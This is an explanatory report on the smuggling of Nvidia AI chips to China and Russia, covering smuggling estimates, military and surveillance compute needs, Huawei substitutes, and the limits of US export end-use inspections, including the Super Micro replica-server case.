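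Finding every missing chip in a Malaysian warehouse would settle whether the chips were smuggled, but not whether they were used for military purposes. Megaspeed sells remote access, and Nvidia has said that the export rules permit its cloud services, so Chinese customers could have used chips that never left Malaysia. The most useful documents would be Megaspeed's customer list and its logs of who rented what.

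### How many chips were smuggled

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest, about 25,000, is a personal judgement that two Biden administration officials gave Bloomberg in 2025, without a published calculation.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that 140,000 chips were diverted to China in 2024 alone. Its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI, which borrowed their method, gives the ranges as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives a total of about 120,000. The range for chips per seller is wide because it is based on a few interviews, in which some dealers mentioned dozens of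 chips a month and others a single order for 2,000.

Epoch AI's newer estimate combines this approach with another that starts from known cases. Its researchers counted about 157,000 allegedly diverted or missing chips in prosecutions and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. They reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

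The total depends more on the assumed detection rate than on any of the evidence. The 157,000 known chips imply a total of about 200,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, but almost 1.6 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI accepts that the evidence doesn't show which rate is right. The estimates based on known cases and on sellers roughly agree, at 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents respectively, but they rely on some of the same press reports, so their agreement is only modest confirmation. A similar estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk is not independent either, because it started from the CNAS figure.

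The December indictment may require a revision of Epoch AI's count, which treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate. Together, the two cases account for more than four-fifths of the chips on its list. If the chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory include those in the servers Shao allegedly bought for the company, Epoch AI counted some chips twice. If front companies imported those servers, the chips wouldn't be in Megaspeed's import records, and Epoch AI wouldn't have counted them twice.

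The next table compares these estimates with the 56 chips that C4ADS found in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. It gives numbers of chips, not H100-equivalents, a unit in which a newer, faster chip counts as more than one.

| Estimate | Period | Chips, with 90% range where given | Method | The 56 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Biden officials | Up to mid-2025 | 25,000 | Personal judgement | 1 in 450 |
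| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | Sellers multiplied by sales | 1 in 2,500 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | Known cases and sellers combined | 1 in 5,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | Known cases and sellers combined | 1 in 8,300 |

C4ADS found the 56 chips in records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, which doesn't match any of these periods. The closest comparison is half of Epoch AI's figure for 2025, and the 56 chips are about 1 in 2,500 of that. Some of them may have been smuggled years earlier, or may be A100s that entered China lawfully, which would make the true share smaller.

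Even if C4ADS had found only one in every hundred chips that universities bought, the total would be 5,600, or 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Nearly all the smuggled chips therefore went to buyers whom no public record identifies. These buyers may be mostly commercial, since technology companies have the money and the need for thousands of chips at a time, but the estimates can't confirm this. Epoch AI notes that its evidence on resale comes from the chip market, not from end users.

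### Nvidia modules in Russian drones

The best physical evidence of military use comes from a different country and a much smaller product, Nvidia's Jetson range of compact computers for robots, cameras and drones. A Jetson module fits in the palm of a hand and combines a modest GPU with an ordinary processor, so a machine can analyse video without sending it to a data centre.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The agency found that the drone carried a small Chinese-made computer built around a Jetson Orin module. It said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, and probably navigated by comparing its camera view with stored images of the ground. That would let the drone keep flying when Ukrainian forces jam satellite navigation. In the same month a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, described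 a version of the Shahed attack drone that also carried a Jetson Orin and a thermal camera.

Ukraine is a party to the war and wants to pressure the companies whose parts it finds, but it publishes photographs of the components, which other engineers can compare with the manufacturer's own. Independent researchers have also found similar hardware. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported an older Jetson module in Russia's Lancet attack drone.

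This is stronger evidence of use than anything in the Chinese records, because someone installed the module in a weapon that flew. It is less conclusive about what the software did, because a Jetson can run a model that recognises vehicles, but it can also stabilise a picture or compress video for an operator. To confirm that a drone chose its own targets, investigators would need to recover the program from its memory or observe its behaviour in several attacks.

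Investigators can also learn little from the module about its supply route. Students and robot makers in most of the world can buy Jetsons from shops without a licence, and the module is far below the export limits for AI chips. Russia is an exception because the US has required licences for a very wide range of electronics going there since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A recent Jetson in a Russian drone is therefore very probably diverted hardware. A serial number might identify the first distributor, but a distributor that sells thousands of modules may not know which customer passed one on.

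### AI servers shipped from India to Russia

Russia has also obtained much more powerful machines. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported customs data showing that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year. The servers were worth about $300 million. The model holds eight AI chips from Nvidia or AMD, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900 chips.

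The servers probably did contain such chips, since the price comes to about $270,000 each, far more than an empty chassis would cost. That is very close to the average for the shipments that C4ADS traced and to the price Lui allegedly paid in California.

Nothing on record shows what Russia did with the servers. The recipients listed in the customs data were trading companies, and the final user could be a bank, a search engine company, an oil company looking for deposits or a weapons institute. Any of these would have struggled to buy such servers legally. Russia's war makes military use more plausible than it would be elsewhere, but it doesn't show who owns any particular server.

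The servers and the drones may be connected, because someone had to train any model that the drones use to recognise targets, and a Jetson is poorly suited to training. The developers could have used servers like those from India, older hardware or rented computers abroad. A researcher who recovered a model from a drone might try the fingerprint method that Unemployment Labs used on DeepSeek's V4. But that method has worked on large language models whose developers publish the weights, and a small vision model that Russian engineers adapted from someone else's might preserve traces of only the original developer's chips.

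## How much computing these uses need

Most recorded military and university purchases are for two to a few dozen chips. Nvidia argues that such quantities are too small to matter. Whether it is right depends on how much computing the buyers' tasks require, which can be estimated from a model's size and a chip's speed.

### Nvidia's case

John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more. The PLA's requests are for far fewer chips, and the newspaper took this as a sign that China relies at least partly on its own chipmakers. In Reuters' October 2025 investigation *China's next-generation weapons*, Rizzo said that reusing small quantities of old products "doesn't enable anything new". He also called military use of restricted chips a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance.

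Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military doesn't want the chips. "They simply can't rely on it," he said of American technology in a CNN interview, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Says China's Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025). In a longer extract in PC Gamer, he argues that the US could limit access at any time and that China already has plenty of computing capacity.

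This is sensible advice for an army planning a command network that must last for decades. It applies much less to research, because a chip already in a laboratory keeps working when Washington tightens the rules. Huang also predicted that the two countries' militaries "will not seek each other's technology out", but hundreds of PLA tenders contradict this. Bresnick reports that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA is "aggressively" seeking US chips.

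Huang conceded at the start of December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Deutscher's *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (2026). Diversion to China does not by itself establish military use. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* compares his House testimony with his earlier statements. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he still defends selling chips there.

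Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips fairly describes the largest AI systems, but many military and police tasks need far fewer. The analyst Michael Deng told Bloomberg that one eight-chip server could adapt an open model for weapons work. He called that amount of hardware "research lab-scale".

### Matching faces from a million cameras

Suppose a million cameras each send one cropped face a second to a data centre. A recognition network with about 100 layers, a common size for accurate systems, needs roughly 25 billion operations to turn a small face image into a vector. Processing a million faces a second therefore takes 25 billion × 1 million = 25,000 trillion operations a second.

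An A100 can do up to 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024). Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they spend much of the time waiting for data. If an A100 runs at a quarter of its peak speed, or 156 trillion operations a second, the system needs about 160 A100s (25,000 ÷ 156), which would fill 20 servers.

The size of the network and the 25% are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A network ten times as large would need 1,600 chips. The number of faces is probably too high, since it comes to 86 billion a day, or about 60 for every person in China.

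The older T4, which the export limits never covered, peaks at about 130 trillion operations a second. On the same assumptions, the million cameras would need about 770 T4s. The eight T4s in the Chengmai County contract could process 10,400 faces a second (8 × 32.5 trillion operations a second ÷ 25 billion operations per face), or about 50 for each of the county's 210 cameras. A single school needs even less computing, and Yanqi used only door terminals and gaming cards.

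Searching the database can take more computing than making the vectors. If each vector has 512 numbers, one comparison takes about 1,000 operations. A watch list of five million people adds 5 billion operations per face, a fifth of what it takes to make the vector. Comparing every face with all 1.4 billion people in China would add 1.4 trillion operations per face and require about 9,000 more A100s. Engineers avoid this by sorting the database into groups of similar faces. If the software searches only 1% of the entries, the system needs about 90 more A100s instead.

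The calculation also leaves out the work of decompressing video and finding the faces in it. If the cameras don't do this themselves, it could easily need more hardware than recognizing the faces does. But cheap video chips can handle most of it, so it doesn't create much demand for restricted chips.

### Running a 70-billion-parameter model

The PLA laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 wanted to use them with two language models, "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. The numbers in the names are billions of parameters, or weights. Each weight normally takes two bytes, so the larger model needs 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs 64 gigabytes.

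An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the larger model with 20 gigabytes to spare, and a third can hold the smaller one. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, about nine times what the larger model's weights require.

A unit could manage with even less hardware by storing each weight in one byte, which shrinks the larger model to 70 gigabytes, small enough for a single H100. This usually does little harm to the model's performance. In a test cited by Gupta and colleagues, it changed a standard measure of how well a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, predicts text by only about 0.02%.

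The spare memory would let the laboratory serve many people at once. A model with the same design as Meta's Llama 70B stores about 0.33 megabytes for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so an 8,000-token document takes about 2.6 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights take up 140, which leaves 500, enough for about 190 such documents. Two servers could work on about 380 at a time, which is more than a laboratory is likely to need.

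The laboratory may instead have wanted to retrain the model on its own data. Standard training takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for the correction to it, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. For 70 billion weights, that is 1,120 gigabytes, which fits on sixteen H100s but not on eight. The match is some evidence that the laboratory planned to retrain the model, but it may have wanted the extra chips for its physics simulations. Other methods train only a small set of added weights and need less memory, so they would fit on one server.

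### A month of training on eight A100s

In 2025 Harbin Institute of Technology announced that it had bought a system with eight A100s. In the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training, an A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that peak, a reasonable rate for a well-run job, one A100 does about 125 trillion operations a second and eight do about 1,000 trillion, or 10¹⁵. Over a 30-day month, or 2.6 million seconds, the system would complete about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations.

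Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, but Rizzo's 100,000 chips give a rough idea of the scale. An H100 peaks at about 988 trillion 16-bit operations a second and does about 395 trillion at 40% of that peak. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 100,000 of them complete about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations (395 trillion × 100,000 × 7.8 million). Harbin's machine would take almost 10,000 years to do the same. The largest runs of 2026 may well be bigger, since newer chips are faster.

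DeepSeek's V3 was relatively cheap to train, but it still took 2.788 million chip-hours. Eight H800s would need about 40 years to do that much work, and eight A100s would need more than a century, because each does only about a third as many operations a second as an H800. The sixteen H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University's cybersecurity school rented for seven months provide only about 81,000 chip-hours, or 3% of what V3 took.

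Nvidia is therefore right that nobody could train a leading model on purchases like these, but few laboratories need to. Training a standard image-recognition network from scratch on 1.2 million photographs takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which Harbin's machine could do in under an hour. The same approach works for photographs of ships or tanks. In a month, the machine could also retrain an eight-billion-parameter language model on about 54 billion tokens, the equivalent of several hundred thousand books. A specialised military project would probably run out of suitable data before computing power.

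This amount of computing is also cheap to rent. Baptista found a 2026 contract that gave the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences access to H800s at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that price, renting eight chips for a month would cost 57,600 yuan, or about $8,100.

### Documented purchases by scale

The table sorts tasks by roughly how many A100-class or H100-class chips they need. It includes a tender from a state-run AI institute in Hefei for eight H200s to power a "quantum AI model", according to NDTV. The last row includes the data centres planned for Xinjiang and Qinghai. 3DTested notes that the 80,500 chips intended for the largest site could train advanced language models.

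| Chips | Tasks | Purchases, requests and plans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | Running or adapting an open model; training an image recogniser; matching faces for a county | Two H200s for a management school; 24 rented A100s for fluid dynamics | Baptista |
| 1 to 50 | Modelling signatures | Sixteen H100s for a PLA laboratory | McFaul and Bresnick |
| 1 to 50 | Cracking passwords | Four A100 servers for a Cyberspace Force unit | The New York Times |
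| 1 to 50 | "Quantum AI model" | Eight H200s for the Hefei institute | NDTV |
| Hundreds | Matching faces from a million cameras; running a model for a large organisation | Paratera's contract with the PLA, worth perhaps 210 H200s for a year | WireScreen |
| Thousands | Training a model like DeepSeek V3 | Possibly the 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology | WireScreen |
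| Tens of thousands or more | Training the largest models | 115,000 H100s and H200s planned for Xinjiang and Qinghai | 3DTested |

The 474-node cluster is the main exception to Nvidia's description of the PLA's purchases as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Its chips are unknown, but the contract price sets a rough upper limit on their number. At the prices Chinese universities paid in 2026, 396 million yuan would buy about 3,200 A800s or 1,500 H100s and nothing else. The cluster could contain far fewer of these chips, or none. For comparison, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3.

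No public record shows a military body buying tens of thousands of restricted chips.

Most of the tasks are small, which also weakens the case against Nvidia in one respect. A laboratory that needs only eight of its chips could probably do the same work with slightly more Chinese ones.

### Whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

Huawei's chips can mostly handle running finished models. According to Live in the Future, the Ascend 910B, an older Huawei AI chip, has 64 gigabytes of memory, so three of them could hold a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's V4 also runs on Huawei chips, and its release set off a rush of orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Manila Times' *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). Landship, a company that fits AI systems to Chinese military vehicles, has said that its technology uses Huawei chips to identify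 targets in satellite images. That claim comes from a promotional paper reviewed by Reuters, but the task is well within the chips' abilities.

Speed is a bigger difference. To generate each token, a chip normally has to read all the weights it holds. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second from memory and the 910B about 1.8, so one H200 can generate tokens up to 2.7 times as fast. Huawei's Ascend 950 generation narrows the gap. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought the training version forward by three quarters but admits that it can't meet demand.

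Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. In June 2026 Bresnick estimated that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips that year, providing less than 1% of the computing capacity its US competitors produce. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even two million Huawei chips in 2026 would provide only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* relays a Bloomberg report that memory shortages could limit output of one important model, the 950DT, to the low hundreds of thousands this year. DeepSeek wants so many Huawei chips that it has asked Chinese officials to encourage faster delivery.

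Nvidia says that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications "with millions to spare". It is plausible that China has enough for its military, but the shortage makes a surplus of millions hard to believe, unless Nvidia is counting older and weaker chips. If the PLA needed 10,000 of Huawei's newest chips, that would be little more than 1% of Bresnick's production figure, and the government could put the military ahead of companies like DeepSeek.

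Beijing is also pushing the military towards domestic technology, and many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require it. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Shanxi 100 Trust, the computer maker that relies on Huawei processors, has won defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. Jamestown's Sunny Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claim to supply only domestic hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this independently.

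Military researchers still use Nvidia's chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons mentioned A100s. The same institutions filed 15 AI patents that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. The A100 mentions may partly reflect old equipment, since Reuters couldn't tell when the chips had been exported.

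Software is probably the main reason buyers keep asking for new Nvidia chips. Most AI research code runs on Nvidia hardware without changes, but moving it to Huawei's can take an engineer weeks. For a laboratory with one server and a six-month deadline, that time may matter more than the price of the chips. Deng also told Bloomberg that adapting a model would be "significantly faster" on H200s than on domestic chips.

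Some buyers want the better hardware enough to disguise their requests. Live in the Future describes an October 2025 filing by China National Nuclear Corporation that named the H20 but specified performance far beyond that chip's capability. The New York Times raises another possibility, that some military buyers want to take Nvidia's chips apart to copy them or find their weaknesses. This would take only a handful of chips, but they would have to be Nvidia's rather than domestic ones.

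### Whether hardware controls can stop small uses

*Whack-a-Chip*, a November 2024 paper by three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that hardware controls were futile. Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent had just released. Tencent had trained it on H20 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence at the time.

Gupta and colleagues explained how software had made up for weaker chips. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each token, so it takes less arithmetic to train than an ordinary model of the same size. Tencent also stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast, and divided the model among many chips. The H20 has more memory than a standard H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), which helps with dividing the model.

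They expected the US to respond by restricting more chips, Nvidia to design new ones just below the limits, and Chinese companies to train models on those. They also pointed out that a limit on chip performance applies regardless of what a model is for. A model that finds illegal fishing boats can also find warships. They suggested that the US identify the most dangerous uses and test how well models trained on restricted hardware could work for those uses, instead of relying on broad limits.

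Later events partly support them, since the US did restrict the H20, though only for a few months. Their argument is also strong for small tasks. A smuggling network that loses nine out of ten shipments could still supply a laboratory that needs eight chips, and every estimate of the total number of smuggled chips is thousands of times larger than eight.

But Tencent's success doesn't show that the limits had no effect. The paper puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 15% of the H100's. Training the same model on H20s could therefore take up to six or seven times as many chips or as much time. Tencent is rich enough to pay for this, but it still has fewer chips left for its next model.

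The controls also raise the price of smuggled or resold chips, but the added cost is modest for small buyers. Shenzhen University paid about $36,000 for each of its three H100s. If an unrestricted buyer would have paid about $30,000 each, the university paid $18,000 extra in total. The same markup on 100,000 chips would add $600 million, although the price would be a much smaller obstacle than finding that many chips.

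Delay is harder to measure. Costello estimates it at about a year for the PLA. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". His remark is some evidence that the PLA has a use for American chips, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect was, because an officer might exaggerate the harm to win more funding or play it down to seem independent.

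Bresnick accepts that smuggling will continue and that stricter controls wouldn't threaten all of China's military AI. He supports the controls as "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time", and argues that the US should use that time to protect its forces against the AI-enabled surveillance China is developing.

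## Inspections and why they rarely establish use

US officials can ask to see exported hardware in person. BIS uses these end-use checks to confirm that a buyer is genuine and that the goods are where the exporter said they would be. Inspectors can often establish where a server is, but they are much less likely to learn what it does, and they seldom reach hardware that smugglers have already moved.

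### How an end-use check works

BIS can check a buyer before granting a licence or after the goods arrive. Before a sale, an officer visits the proposed buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. A company that wants 500 AI servers, for example, should have a building with enough power and cooling to run them. After shipment, the officer asks to see the goods. Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, do most of the checks, but BIS also sends agents from the United States and uses embassy trade staff.

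A post-shipment visit for AI chips is mainly a stock count. Avellar and Grunewald describe how inspectors should carry it out. The company first sends them the export licence, the end-use statement (its declaration of what the goods are for), a list of serial numbers, a plan of the server racks and the shipping records. On site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those reported to BIS. They also look at the company's equipment database, take photographs and write a report.

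Checking a sample of servers usually reveals a large loss but can easily miss a small one. If a data centre should hold 1,000 servers and inspectors ask to see 30 chosen at random, they have about a 96% chance of picking at least one missing server when 100 are gone. The chance falls to about 26% when only ten are gone. Ten eight-chip servers would still be more than most of the Chinese universities in the procurement records bought.

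Inspectors also need a reliable list of the chips that should be at a site. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show what a company has received over the years, not what is at a site today. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep them and report twice a year. Even without a list, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

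If BIS can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List. Exporters then can't ship to that buyer under licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying. They also need a signed statement from the buyer, even for goods that require no licence. BIS can also put the buyer on the harsher Entity List, fine it or pass the case to prosecutors. It can take any of these steps without learning what anyone did with the missing goods.

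### Staff, money and stalled cases

BIS has few people for this work. In the early 2020s it carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide and had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The checks were for every kind of controlled product, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so only some involved AI servers. These figures predate most of the known chip smuggling and may have changed.

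The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully make up for a small budget and outdated technology. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some inspections, but no such system exists yet.

Some former and current officials blame the Commerce Department's leaders more than its budget. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that former officials allege the department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, failed to act on evidence of smuggling. A source in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) says cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI.

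The best-known example is the inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singapore company with about 50,000 Nvidia chips missing from its inventory. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises reporting by The New York Times, most of it from unnamed officials. Commerce investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel contacted them, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. The Justice Department later requested the case and took it over. In November 2026, senators wrote to Commerce, the State Department and the White House asking them to preserve their records on the matter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

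The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". The transfer didn't end the inquiry, since prosecutors alleged in December that a Chinese businessman had smuggled servers on Megaspeed's behalf. But if the insiders are right, the number of violations BIS has announced is a poor guide to how many its investigators suspected.

### China's control over visits

Under a 2004 arrangement between the US and China, China's Ministry of Commerce schedules BIS visits to companies in China, and its officials accompany the inspectors. The ministry can therefore delay a check for months, and a company always knows when the inspectors are coming.

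On 7 October 2022, the day it issued the first AI chip controls, BIS introduced a policy meant to discourage host governments from delaying checks. If a government has prevented a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List. If the government still hasn't allowed the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. BIS also put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day.

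Cooperation improved quickly. BIS completed enough checks to take about 25 Chinese organisations off the list in December 2022 and another 27 in August 2023. The ministry evidently would rather allow supervised visits than have Chinese companies lose access to American goods.

That threat works only on companies that still buy American goods lawfully. The Seven Sons are already on the Entity List, so BIS has little left to threaten them with. They are also among the most likely places to find restricted chips in defence research. The policy did more to open ordinary commercial buyers to inspection, and their hardware is less worrying.

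### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution over AI chips is also the best-documented example of people allegedly deceiving inspectors. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, sets out the original March 2026 charges. The defendants were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Steven Chang, who managed its business in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

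Liaw and Chang allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment doesn't name, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the US and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repackaged them and shipped them to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false records that named the buyer as the end user.

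The pass-through company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In the announcement, prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they don't allege that all of the servers went there.

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team inspected the buyer's stock and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working replicas and that the real machines were already in China. Some of the replicas were allegedly displayed again that December for a Commerce Department inspection, where Sun is said to have answered questions under a false identity. The announcement describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't make clear whether it worked.

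Even a genuine count of 2,107 servers would have left much of what the company bought unaccounted for. At $281,000 each, the price in the separate EarthMade case, that many servers would cost about $590 million, just under a quarter of the company's total purchases. The true share may be higher because newer models cost more, but an auditor who compared the count with total purchases would probably have had reason to ask where the rest were.

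The replicas were meant to defeat the simplest part of an inspection, confirming that the machines are there. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of everyone they meet against names the company supplied in advance, look for signs of tampering on labels, and make sure that the equipment works. These precautions would make it much harder to pass off replicas. They wouldn't have shown how the real servers were being used, because by December the servers from the spring shipments could have been running in China for seven months.

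Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November. The four counts include conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice (*Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, China Economic Review, 2026). Sun is under home detention in New York and will be sentenced in September 2027.

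Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to Fox News, the company said publicly in March that it had put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

### Nvidia's checks on its customers

Because BIS has so few inspectors, much of the checking falls to the companies that sell the hardware. In December 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its products had reached China. Nvidia then asked Super Micro, Dell and other large distributors to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia, according to Reuters' *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up*, which relays a report by The Information. Prosecutors allege that one of Super Micro's founders was involved in diverting servers at the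 time.

Nvidia later did more of the checking itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had sent inspectors to customers, phoned them to check that they were genuine businesses and cut its list of approved buyers by more than half. *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia staff have visited customers' data centres to verify the hardware, and that Taiwan had detained an Nvidia employee over allegations of forgery and breach of trust connected to the Super Micro case. Nobody has accused Nvidia of wrongdoing in that case.

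US officials were still dissatisfied, and in October 2026 they reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). A New York Times investigation later found that the company had repeatedly overlooked signs that its chips were ending up in China, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026).

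Senators had made a related criticism in a March letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. They argued that if Nvidia couldn't stop customers in Southeast Asia from diverting chips, it was "extremely implausible" that it could control who used the chips it shipped directly to China, or how. The senators have a point about use, which is no easier to check in a licensed data centre than anywhere else. Location is easier to check, because a licensed H200 has a declared address in China, so an inspector at least knows where to look for it.

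Nvidia's public position has changed. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, and after the Super Micro arrests Nvidia called enforcement "rigorous and effective" (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). According to the Fortune commentary *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), by December 2026 Huang was telling senators about "sources of leakages" in the supply chain.

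Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls in November (Prickett (2026), in *Nvidia clamps down on export rules*). Soon afterwards it announced three senior posts, for compliance, security and intelligence (Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). These changes could make Nvidia better at recognising a shell company, but they give it no new way to see what a customer runs. Its inspectors also still have to judge companies that Nvidia would like to keep as customers.

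### Whether the machine is there, who runs it and what it runs

An inspector can confirm where a server is by finding it, switching it on and reading its serial numbers. If the server is genuine and the records are accurate, this leaves little doubt.

Establishing who runs the machine takes more work. The inspector can ask for the lease, the electricity bill and the list of people with accounts. In a company's private server room, these will probably all lead to the same organisation. In a commercial data centre, the building, the servers and the jobs running on them may belong to three organisations in three countries.

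What the machine runs is the hardest thing to establish, even if everyone cooperates. Suppose the Chinese Ministry of Commerce has scheduled a visit to the invented engineering institute from the earlier example, which has eight H100s. The inspector finds all eight chips, and the serial numbers match. A monitoring screen shows them all running a job called "train_v3". An engineer says the job trains a model to identify crops in satellite images and shows the inspector some of the images.

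Even if all of this is true, someone may still have used the same server on Monday night to train a model to recognise warships. That training could take less than an hour. A two-hour visit once a year covers about 0.02% of the time the machine could be working, and the institute knows the date weeks in advance.

The past year's job logs probably wouldn't show whether the institute had done military work. To find out what a job did, a specialist would need the code and data, and perhaps several days to study them. The institute could refuse to provide these for an ordinary reason, as a hospital would refuse to hand over patients' scans, so a refusal isn't good evidence of military work either.

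End-use checks work better for equipment that leaves physical traces. If an inspector finds a precision machine tool in a missile factory, the half-finished parts beside it probably show what it makes. A GPU server produces files, which its users can copy to another building in minutes. A connection to a radar test bench, for example, may suggest the server's use, but a server in an ordinary computer room could be doing almost anything.

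Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective for confirming location. For confirming use, they give a low rating to comparing the buyer's declaration with its line of business. That comparison might catch a furniture importer that claims to need 500 servers for medical research, but not an aerospace university that says it studies airliners.

### Hardware that inspectors never see

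An inspector working from a licence or an export filing goes to the declared address, but diverted hardware is usually no longer there. If the servers have gone to China, an honest inspection at that address can establish at most that they are missing.

An inspection can be useful if it shows that hardware is missing. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Megaspeed attracted attention partly because it had imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold. But an inspector in Malaysia or Singapore would need help from a broker, a bank or the Chinese government to trace a missing server to its user.

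Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency focused mainly on visiting known facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began considering everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities when deciding what to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that export inspectors likewise combine visits with other information.

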